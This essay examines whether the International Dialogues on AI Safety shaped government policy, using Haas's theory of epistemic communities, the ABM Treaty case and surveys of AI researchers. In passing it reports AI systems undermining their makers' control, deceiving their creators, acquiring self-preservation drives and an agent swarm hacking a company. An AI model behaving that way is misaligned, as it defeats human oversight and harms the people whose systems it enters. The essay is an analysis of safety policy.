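# Epistemic communities and common causes in claims that scientist dialogues shaped AI policy

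## Scientist dialogues on AI safety and the influence claimed for them

Since October 2023, prominent computer scientists from China and the West have met five times to agree on what governments should do about the dangers of advanced AI. Each of these meetings, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has led to a joint statement. Over the same years, governments and intergovernmental bodies have issued their own declarations, laws, frameworks and plans on AI. Some ideas appear in both sets of documents, and people close to the dialogues take this as a sign that the dialogues shaped policy.

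In the earliest and clearest example, the scientists released their first statement on 31 October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains the full text. A day later, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of "frontier" AI (the most capable systems of the day) issued the Bletchley Declaration. According to China Daily, 28 countries signed it, including China and the United States. The signatories of both texts treat frontier AI as a source of grave risk and want countries to handle that risk together.

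One day left the scientists little time to influence the diplomats, though the scientists had met earlier in October. The scientists and the diplomats' advisers may instead have been listening to the same people all along. Which explanation is right matters for funding as well as for credit. A foundation that believes a few days of talks changed a declaration of 28 states will pay for more such talks. If the declaration would have read the same without them, the foundation might do better to pay for research or for technical staff in a ministry.

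IDAIS is part of an older practice, the Track II dialogue, in which people from different countries meet to discuss a policy question without speaking for their governments, though some may be close to them. Diplomats call talks between governments "Track One". According to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), think tanks and universities often run Track II dialogues, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology who took part in several on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people there speak more candidly and feel no need to reach a consensus "that would become public".

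The IDAIS participants seek a consensus and publish it, which makes the series unusually useful for studying influence. Outsiders can compare its five published documents with official texts, whereas for a dialogue that publishes nothing they have only the participants' memories. IDAIS is not the only such dialogue, however. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count by Concordia AI of 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. An official text that resembles one dialogue's statement may owe as much to another dialogue that published nothing.

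### The five meetings

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The Forum began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

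| Meeting | Date | Hosts and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI |
| Venice | Early September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London (Royal Society) | 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

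The signatories at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, called for specific measures as well as general cooperation. They wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres, and to track AI incidents. Independent auditors would examine developers' security and the safety of their models. The signatories also wanted "red lines", limits on an AI system's behaviour that, if crossed, would oblige its operators to shut down the system and all its copies immediately. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

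The Ditchley statement left open what the red lines should be, and the Beijing meeting specified them five months later. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024), the scientists there agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...", or act to increase its own power unduly. They also ruled out systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, or can mislead their creators about the chance of crossing one of the other lines. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, said he had found "remarkable agreement" on all this. His remark reflects well on the meeting, but scientists from rival countries who agreed within two days may have already held these views when they arrived, which makes it harder to credit the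 meeting with the ideas.

The Venice meeting focused on enforcement. Participants proposed that national AI safety authorities sign emergency preparedness agreements with one another, covering model registration, incident reporting, tripwires (warning signs fixed in advance) and plans for what to do if something went wrong. Developers of models above set thresholds would have to present a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the model is safe, before releasing it. Participants also proposed research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims about AI safety. The Venice text reused a phrase from Ditchley Park, that AI safety is a "global public good". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* took its headline from the phrase but placed the first IDAIS meeting at Bletchley Park, where the governments had met, rather than Ditchley Park, a small error that shows how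 easily the scientists' meeting and the governments' summit are confused.

By July 2025 the scientists could cite experiments. In Shanghai they presented case studies and warned that some existing AI systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own record of the first four meetings, lists the measures they requested in response: compulsory safety evaluations and monitoring, red lines that an international body could help to verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

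The fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, dealt with misuse by people. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the central warning that, within a year, groups and individuals with very little capacity of their own would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. The full statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), makes the most detailed demands of the series. It calls on governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release, and to fix these in a "legal compact" because voluntary promises are not enough. It also calls for companies that synthesise DNA to be required to screen their orders, and for the leading AI countries, above all the United States and China, to set up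 ways to share warnings of AI-enabled attacks across borders.

The statements follow developments in AI. The scientists discussed deception after laboratories had documented it, and hacking after AI systems could, as they wrote in London, find weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Officials can read about the same experiments and break-ins, so some of the scientists' apparent influence on governments may come from both groups reacting to the same events.

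### Who claims influence, and on what evidence

The organisers were open about wanting to reach governments. Their October 2023 announcement said the first meeting aimed, among other things, to "inform intergovernmental processes". A few participants have commented on whether they succeeded, Ya-Qin Zhang most plainly. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the press release that followed the Venice meeting of September 2024, he said that the results and statements of IDAIS had served as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments" in making their policies and regulations, "including China".

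Zhang may well know things that outsiders do not, but he was one of the four founders of the series, and his remark appeared in its publicity. He named no law, ministry or passage in the press release, so readers cannot check his claim. He could also be right that an official in Beijing used the IDAIS statement as a reference, even if the statement did not change policy. For example, she could have cited it to defend a clause she had already written, because the support of two Turing Award winners would help her in an argument with another department.

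The other evidence from inside the series is about how the statements were received. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' report on Beijing, reports that the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". In Venice the audience included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. In Shanghai the scientists again met senior Chinese officials, along with executives of Chinese technology companies. These meetings are some evidence of influence, since officials cannot act on a statement that never reaches them, but they fall well short of showing that the officials acted. Officials often express enthusiasm to distinguished foreign guests, and the organisers did not say who these officials were or what they did afterwards.

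Bolder and better-documented claims come from Track II dialogues other than IDAIS. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI, told KPBS that such talks prepared the ground for a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He said the agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". Shanahan was claiming that the two leaders would not have agreed without the dialogues, and he had taken part in the meetings he was crediting.

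Sarah Beran's account is more modest than Zhang's and much more useful, because it comes from a government official and describes how the dialogues contributed to a specific policy. She was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council when Beijing broke off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials wanted to resume them. "We floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues", she told KPBS, about the level and topics of renewed talks, and officials then took the results into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to resume the military talks.

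Yet by Beran's account, the American ideas started inside the government, and the White House brought them to the private experts. The Track II meetings were useful because they let officials test a proposal at little risk. An outsider who compared notes from those meetings with what the two leaders later agreed would have found the same plan in both, with the dialogue coming first, and might have concluded that the experts had invented it.

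The official dialogue on AI between the United States and China is the latest development that might be credited to scientist dialogues. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the two countries had established the official dialogue, and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Advocates of Track II were making their case in the weeks around the announcement. Shanahan and Beran spoke two days before it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the same month that the unofficial dialogues had "surfaced critical AI safety risks", which describes what the experts noticed and leaves open whether any government changed course.

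IDAIS may have influenced Bessent's announcement, but so may a cyberattack in July 2026. In 2023 the scientists asked governments to track AI incidents, in 2024 to report them to one another, and in April 2026 to share warnings between Washington and Beijing. Then, in July, a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that a likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An attack of that kind can put a warning system on two governments' agendas without help from any scientist. But the attack cannot fully explain the announcement, because Trump and Xi had discussed an official AI dialogue in May, two months before it and one month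 after the London meeting. There is also little official wording to compare with the scientists' own, because the September summit closed without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

### Two pupils and a misprint

A common cause is an earlier factor that produces two later things, so that they occur together though neither produced the other. For example, two pupils in the same class give the same wrong date for a battle in their homework. Their teacher suspects copying and takes the pupil who handed hers in a day earlier for the source. Then he finds the same wrong date in the textbook, which is the common cause. Once he knows about the misprint, the order in which the pupils handed in their work is only weak evidence that one copied from the other.

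Two pupils may give the same wrong date because they used the same textbook, and a scientists' statement and an official text may likewise agree because they share a source. That source could be a paper that everyone in the field has read, an alarming experiment, or an adviser who worked on both documents. Bengio, for example, helped to found IDAIS and also chaired an international report meant to inform governments' decisions on AI. A shared wrong date is good evidence of some connection between the pupils, because there are so many wrong dates to choose from. A shared opinion that AI could be dangerous and that countries should cooperate is much weaker evidence, since people with no connection at all could arrive at it.

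If the resemblance is close enough to need explaining, it could come from direct influence, which is the explanation the organisers prefer, or from convergence. Direct influence means that the dialogue changed an official text that would otherwise have differed in content or come later. For the first pair of documents, this implies that without the Ditchley Park meeting, some line of the Bletchley Declaration would have been missing, milder or delayed until a later summit. Convergence means that many experts came to agree because they met the same arguments, evidence or events, with no single meeting responsible. In that case, the Declaration would have come out the same, on the same day, without the Ditchley meeting.

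A single text can also reflect both a common cause and the influence of a dialogue. Experts in Beijing might have wanted red lines for AI before March 2024, for reasons unrelated to IDAIS. The Beijing statement might then have given a ministry a short, signed list to adopt months before its own staff would have finished one. In that case, the dialogue would deserve a fair amount of credit for the timing, though not for the idea.

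For convergence to work across borders, experts need a way to reach the same views without a single decisive meeting. The political scientist Peter Haas described one such way, the epistemic community, which is a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, standards of validity and a policy aim.

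## What an epistemic community is and how its influence is shown

Governments often have to make policy on problems that their own officials barely understand. Haas (1992) argued in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* that they then turn to networks of experts, and that a single network can lead several governments to similar policies. His article introduced a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, in which other political scientists applied the idea to whaling, food aid, banking rules and nuclear arms.

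Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common. The campaign to protect the ozone layer, one of the cases in the special issue, illustrates all four. In the 1980s a group of experts in atmospheric science pressed governments to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans.

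The members of such a group share values, which Haas called normative and principled beliefs. They might think that governments have a duty to protect the atmosphere for later generations. They share causal beliefs, such as that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, that the chlorine breaks down ozone, and that lower emissions would therefore mean less damage. They share notions of validity, meaning standards for judging whether a claim is sound, so they give more weight to a measurement from the upper atmosphere than to a manufacturer's assurance. They also have a common policy enterprise, a practical problem to which they apply their skills because they believe doing so will make people better off. The ozone experts' enterprise was persuading governments to control CFCs.

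Haas's definition is otherwise loose. Economists, engineers and natural scientists can all form epistemic communities. The members may all live in one country and may argue fiercely over new findings. They need not be right, because Haas wanted to explain their political influence whatever the quality of their advice.

### Telling an epistemic community from other groups

Haas sorted the groups that try to affect policy by asking whether their members share values and whether they share causal beliefs.

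| Group | Shared values | Shared causal beliefs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Whale scientists in the dispute over whaling |
| Interest group or social movement | Yes | No | Managers of whaling companies; environmental campaigners |
| Discipline or profession | No | Yes | Economists as a whole |
| Legislators and government agencies | No | No | A parliament |

Economists share a training and a way of analysing problems, but they disagree about what governments should do, so the profession as a whole is not an epistemic community. Haas suggested that a subgroup such as the Keynesians, the followers of John Maynard Keynes, could form one if they worked together on projects that put their beliefs into practice.

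Haas distinguished experts from interest groups by how they would respond to evidence that undermined their position. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, but a whaling company would still want to hunt whales if the population counts turned out to be wrong. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, made a similar distinction. Experts lose their authority with officials if their policy goals come from anything other than their expert knowledge, whereas a lobbying group starts from a fixed agenda and an advocacy network from shared ideals.

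An advocacy coalition is harder to distinguish from an epistemic community, because its members also share beliefs. The political scientist Paul Sabatier defined a coalition as people in various positions, such as campaigners, legislators, officials and researchers, who share basic values and a view of what causes a problem, and who coordinate their activity over time. Unlike members of an epistemic community, they do not need recognised expertise or agreement on how to test a claim. An epistemic community may form one part of a coalition. Haas complained that most studies of policy networks, including coalitions, described who took part without exploring the causal beliefs that participants shared.

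When a dialogue publishes a statement, the signatures show that some distinguished people support the same measures, though they may do so for different reasons. Members of an epistemic community would have the same reasons for supporting the measures and the same standards for judging whether those reasons were good. Determining whether AI safety researchers have both requires evidence from outside the statements.

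Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 publications from 54 disciplines that cited Haas's article, and reported that few of them identified a community by its four shared elements. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who advise on policy. By that definition, IDAIS and almost any panel of professors are epistemic communities, and calling them that does not explain their influence.

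### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas's causal chain begins with officials who do not know what to do. They may be unable to tell whether a policy will succeed because the result depends on what other countries choose. They may also face consequences too numerous and poorly understood to estimate with confidence. For example, a minister who has to decide how much of a gas her country can safely release gets little help from political experience and needs someone to explain how the atmosphere works.

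Officials do not always notice that they need expert help. According to Haas, they often look for it only after a crisis or a failed policy, though experts can also cause the alarm themselves when a scientific finding makes the news. Experts can have an even greater effect when officials have no strong views on a subject because they are regulating it for the first time.

The experts then interpret the problem by explaining its causes, showing how it relates to other problems, and suggesting policies. They may also change what a government thinks is in its interest. For example, the government of a country that makes CFCs may see a ban as a threat to industry until scientists explain how a thinner ozone layer would harm its people.

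Haas stressed that this advice is an interpretation, so experts can disagree about the same data. Dunlop gives an example from her research on growth hormones for cattle and on rbST, a hormone that raises milk yields. Experts in the European Union and the United States drew contrasting conclusions from the same scientific evidence, and their governments used those conclusions to justify different policies. When governments do adopt the same rules, their advisers probably shared some assumptions as well as the evidence.

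In the last step, the experts' views become established in institutions. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine and can outlast the crisis that brought them in. Adler and Haas (1992) concluded in *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* that this is the main way a community's influence persists.

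The chain can produce matching policies in several countries in two ways. Experts may convince one government, which then persuades the others, or members of the same community may advise several governments at once. In the second case, two governments' policies could converge on nearly identical texts without any official or private meeting between them, because the same community advised both.

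Haas thought some officials asked for advice to justify a policy they had already chosen, and to have someone to blame if it went wrong. The imagined official in Beijing who cites two Turing Award winners in defence of her own clause would be an example. But Haas also thought that experts whom officials called in for political reasons sometimes influenced policy more than the officials had intended.

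In the special issue, John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. He found that experts could agree only on matters removed from the main political disputes. Haas concluded that expert networks affect the form of particular policies, but that the balance of power between states still strongly influences how far governments do what the experts want.

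### Haas's standard of proof

For a theory so often applied loosely, this one came with a demanding method. Haas called the necessary research techniques "straightforward but painstaking".

A researcher begins by identifying the community's members. Haas suggested looking for names that recur on delegation lists for intergovernmental meetings, and for the people who write background reports or brief diplomats. The researcher then uses these people's early publications, speeches, testimony to legislatures and interviews to establish what they believed. Early documents are valuable because a belief an expert first recorded after a government acted may be a result of the policy. In fields that rely on models, the researcher can also check whether the members' equations contain the same key variables.

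Next she traces what the members did and shows that they influenced decision-makers at several points. A series of drafts that changes after each round of advice, in the direction the advisers wanted, is much better evidence of influence than a single meeting between a scientist and a minister.

A researcher must also identify credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out. If every faction in a government already favoured a ban on CFCs, the scientists' recommendation of one did not change the policy. She also has to consider other explanations for the officials' actions, such as pressure from industry or from a stronger ally. Haas thought careful counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened without the community could help with this.

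Haas's last requirement was that researchers compare countries and organisations where the community was active with others where it was not, and cover the periods before, during and after its activity. Tracing events inside one government can establish who spoke to whom and when, but it gives only indirect evidence of what that government would have done if no experts had spoken to it. The nearest available substitute for observing that is a similar government without the experts.

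Even a good comparison can mislead because of confounding. A government that already worries about whales is more likely to hire whale scientists, and the same worry may explain its vote for a moratorium. Looking at the period before the scientists arrived partly corrects for this.

The claims made for scientist dialogues look weak by this standard. Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments had used the IDAIS statements as a reference, but did not identify an official text whose drafts anyone could trace. Sarah Beran did trace how the talks on military contacts moved from Track II meetings to formal negotiation, but in her account the process started inside the White House.

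### American arms controllers and the 1972 treaty

The case in the special issue that is most like a dialogue between rival powers concerns nuclear weapons. Adler (1992) argued in *The emergence of cooperation* that a community of American experts played a key role in creating the idea of nuclear arms control. On his account, the American government adopted the idea, it spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries embodied it in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972.

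The treaty restricted the defences that each country could build against the other's missiles. The reasoning was that a country with good defences might believe it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Its rival, fearing this, would build more missiles to overwhelm the defences. If both countries remained vulnerable to retaliation, neither would gain by striking first. Adler noted that most senior American military officers found the arms controllers' theories "odd" because the theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even aim at Soviet forces.

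The idea's oddness helps a historian as the misprint helped the teacher. Two governments that both wanted to avoid a war might have agreed on many things, but it would be surprising if both had arrived at this particular idea independently.

Uncertainty, the first link in Haas's chain, was extreme. There had never been a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders could not learn from experience how one would start or whether anyone could control it. Adler claims that theories and abstract models took the place of experience. His account includes the economist Thomas Schelling, who applied game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) to the arms race. It also includes analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, and physicists who had served in the laboratories that developed radar and the atomic bomb during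 the Second World War.

Some of these people had access to the president. Adler listed the 18 members of the first President's Science Advisory Committee, which advised Dwight Eisenhower. Haas told researchers to look in rosters of this kind. One member, Jerome Wiesner, had earlier been staff director of the Gaither study, an official review of how the country might survive a nuclear attack. In 1965 he wrote that the study's conclusions had convinced him that "it was not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war. He published this seven years before the treaty, so he cannot have adjusted his memories to fit it.

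There were credible alternatives too. William Borden had argued as early as 1946 that a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and he expected active defences to play a part. Other Americans wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or put them under a world government. If Borden's successors had won the argument in Washington, the United States might have built the defences that the treaty restricted.

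Adler found that the community was a collection of factions united mainly by opposition to their rivals. Some scientists who would have preferred disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure. This raises a difficulty for Haas's definition, because people who accept a policy as a stopgap and people who accept it as the goal may be allied out of convenience rather than by the shared values the definition requires. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that recommends Adler's article calls his experts "in many ways similar" to effective altruists, members of a movement with a strong interest in AI safety. Effective altruists may also be divided into factions.

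The main rival explanation comes from structural realism, the view in international relations that the distribution of power between states explains how they act. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, and both had reason to stabilise the arms race regardless of what professors had written. Haas replied that arguments of this kind explain little about the content of an agreement. The balance of power can explain why Washington and Moscow wanted limits of some kind, but it explains less well why they chose to limit defences.

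I find Adler's case stronger for Washington than for Moscow.

 

The American side left memoirs, committee rosters and dated, published theories, but Adler was writing around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, before historians could work with any freedom in its archives. Without internal records, it is hard to tell whether Soviet leaders had accepted the theory or merely decided that the treaty suited them. Persuasion was not automatic, although Western participants in early talks with the East often expected to convince the other side "by logical argument", according to Johan Holst, a Norwegian writer on strategy whom Adler quoted.

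The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met since 1957, were one way for the idea to reach the Soviet Union, and supporters of Track II dialogue like to cite them. But Adler credited the idea to a national group of experts, and wrote that the American government chose it as the basis for its negotiations with the Soviets. On his account, Pugwash did not originate the idea and was not the only way it could reach Moscow. A Soviet official could have learned of the argument against missile defence from a physicist's conference report, one of Schelling's books, or an American negotiator.

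All three routes carried the same argument, so a historian cannot tell from the treaty's wording which of them mattered. To credit Pugwash, she would need something like a memorandum in which a returning Soviet scientist made the argument to his government before American diplomats had done so, followed by signs that the government's position had changed. Without such evidence, she can say that the conferences were part of the community's activity and may have sped it up.

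### A meeting as one channel among many

Haas listed conferences alongside journals, joint research and informal contacts as ways for a community's ideas to spread, and he thought members did not need to meet regularly or formally. In his theory, the community influences policy, and a dialogue is one channel it can use. Evidence that the community changed a policy therefore doesn't show whether the dialogue did, because the community's members might have made the same case to the same officials by telephone.

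To support the point, Haas cited the sociologist Diana Crane, who had studied international scientific and professional associations. She found that political influence came from expert committees, which might have no tie to an association. An "invisible college", an informal network of researchers who know one another's work, cut across all the organisations involved and helped to hold their scattered programmes together. Haas concluded that shared causal beliefs had influenced outcomes more than the channels through which the experts operated.

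This goes a little further than the words he quoted from her, which compare formal associations with less formal groups and do not mention causal beliefs. The comparison is also awkward to use against dialogues, because IDAIS is a small gathering of people who mostly know one another's work and has more in common with an invisible college than with a professional association. Its organisers could reasonably cite Crane's finding in their favour.

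A channel between scientists can matter a great deal when they have few others. If scientists in two countries cannot easily travel, publish together or advise the same bodies, an annual meeting may be the only place where they can test their arguments on each other. They would lose much less by missing the meeting if they shared journals, students and employers.

Meetings can also help create an epistemic community. Haas wrote that national groups may become transnational over time through conferences and other contacts, and that members' ties give them moral support for unpopular beliefs and make them less likely to recant. A dialogue that helped create a community in this way would deserve part of the credit for what its members later achieved through other channels. This argument is weaker if the dialogue's founders already agreed with one another when they sent the invitations.

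### Bargaining, narrow cases and hidden interests

In Haas's account, officials learn from experts. James Sebenius, in a commentary for the same special issue, thought that this account needed a theory of bargaining. In Dunlop's summary of his argument, experts who agree with each other are only a "natural coalition", and they must bargain with people who do not share their beliefs to build the "winning coalition" that gets their policy adopted. The ABM Treaty supports this argument to some extent. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on the same day as an interim agreement on offensive missiles, so each government could make concessions in one agreement in return for gains in the other. A government may accept a clause in such a trade without accepting the experts' reasoning for it.

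Haas had in fact given experts a part in building coalitions, and he left the final choice of policy to politicians. Adler and Haas later described epistemic communities as catalysts in the political process and argued that international cooperation depends on whether states would use their power to support the experts' ideas. These replies allow for bargaining but do not explain how it works. The negotiating record is still needed to explain why one clause survived a negotiation and another was dropped.

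Twenty years after the special issue, Cross criticized the research that had followed it. She found that most studies had looked at a single case and that most of the cases involved scientists, although Haas's definition was much wider. She counted Adler's article among the single-case studies. Haas had asked for comparisons from the start, so the fault lies with the researchers who ignored him. It is a serious fault because researchers who choose one successful treaty and look for the experts behind it will usually find some, but will learn little about the experts who were just as active and had no influence.

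Cross proposed that researchers treat influence as a matter of degree and study how communities work internally. She hypothesized that the more cohesive a community is, the more it is likely to influence policy. Adler's arms controllers don't fit this pattern well, since they were divided into factions and yet, if he is right, had a large part in a major treaty. One case cannot refute a hypothesis about what is likely, but this one suggests that a common opponent can sometimes substitute for cohesion. Cross also described relations between governments and epistemic communities as often highly "synergistic", with each influencing the other. Beran's Track II meetings, to which officials brought their own ideas, fit that description well.

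A more radical objection is that experts have no influence of their own and only pass on the interests of whoever shapes their fields. Haas acknowledged that funding agencies and the prospect of promotion affect which questions scientists study, and that if all technical advice had the same bias, the experts would mask deeper economic forces. Those forces would then be a common cause of both the community's advice and the policy.

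He thought the argument "goes too far", because experts are not all under the same pressures and can correct some distortions over time. He pointed to atmospheric scientists employed by industry who stood by their ozone findings even though this went against their company's immediate interest. He also cited C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds.

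These examples show that individuals can resist pressure once they have a finding or a professional judgement to defend, but not that a field would have asked the same questions under different funders, which is the harder part of the objection. Haas suggested checking for such bias by reading the intellectual history of the disciplines involved. Surveys can also help. Dunlop cites a 2007 survey by Mitchell and colleagues of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that the scientists' place on the left–right scale and their national context both mattered to the policies they preferred. An adviser and a minister may therefore agree partly because they have the same politics, even if the adviser believes that the evidence persuaded them both.

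## Whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community

If AI safety researchers form an epistemic community, they could have put the same ideas into a scientists' statement and a government's declaration even if nobody had met at Ditchley Park. To do that, they would have to agree closely enough to give different officials much the same advice, and the officials would have to listen. Writers who have applied Haas's theory to AI mostly find a community of some kind but disagree about who belongs to it and how much it has changed policy.

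It is hard even to decide who counts as an AI safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the simplest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, does not fit the way safety researchers and their organisations think and talk. Under that definition, an engineer who removes racial bias from hiring software is doing safety research, but most of her colleagues would call her work AI ethics. People who describe their field as AI safety tend to work on keeping very capable systems under control and preventing catastrophes.

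AI safety researchers are a small part of the AI research profession. AI researchers as a whole resemble Haas's economists, who share training but not policy views, and safety researchers resemble the Keynesians among those economists. A survey can therefore show that AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk without showing that safety researchers do.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to classify each paper and author. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and statistical tests ruled out chance. This is good evidence of a network, but weaker evidence for the "deeply insular" structure they describe, because 51 per cent of authors with at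 least two papers had worked on both subjects.

### Shared values

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made the fullest case that AI safety researchers form an epistemic community in *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They studied four settings in which members develop and pass on ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They illustrated how these work together with a hypothetical American computer science student whose beliefs and choice of job are influenced by the same network. She joins a reading group on the future of AI, follows the debates on the forums, and decides to spend her career reducing the risks. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time.

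The values they found come largely from effective altruism and from longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their ethnography as describing a close-knit network that has its own jargon, relies heavily on trust and reputation, and runs some risk of "monoculture", in which everyone makes the same mistakes.

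Haas's first element fits this core group well. But Ahmed and colleagues looked in the places where the most committed members gather, so they were unlikely to find an engineer who works on safety but never reads the forums. They also defined an epistemic community more loosely than Haas did, as a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, so they did not have to show that its members agree on what causes what.

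The term "epistemic community" is a worse fit for the wider group described in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024). Frazier, a law professor, counted anyone with sufficiently serious concerns about AI, including biologists, lawyers and some of the people who build AI systems. He compared the community to a lump of play-doh that "takes the shape of whoever held it last", and accepted that its members may have different motives. They may share little more than a wish to avoid disaster, which ministers and most of the public share too.

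Safety researchers' distinctive value is the priority they give to catastrophes that have not happened yet. Many AI ethics researchers reject this priority. As Roytburg and Miller explain, these critics think a focus on unlikely future disasters takes money and attention away from people AI already harms.

### Shared causal beliefs

Many safety researchers believe that a sufficiently capable AI system could pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. Part of their reasoning is "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal.

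In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about such beliefs. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science and engineering. The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

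| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field concluded that experts see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they cannot. Safety researchers mostly held the second view, and their responses to the first two statements differed substantially from everyone else's. They agreed only moderately with the statement on self-preservation, the one closest to instrumental convergence, and barely differed from the others on it. They may agree more about the danger than about the theory behind it, which is not quite what Haas meant by shared causal beliefs. However,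 the evidence is thin, because only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from across the profession about AI's progress and effects. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest.

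O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a different question and drew a more sceptical conclusion. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers around the world to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, and collected 4,260 usable responses. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, while only 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. O'Donovan and colleagues inferred that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology".

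The inference is too strong, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation may still worry most about fraud, which she considers certain. The survey is also more than two years old, but it shows that safety researchers' main worry was a minority choice in their own profession.

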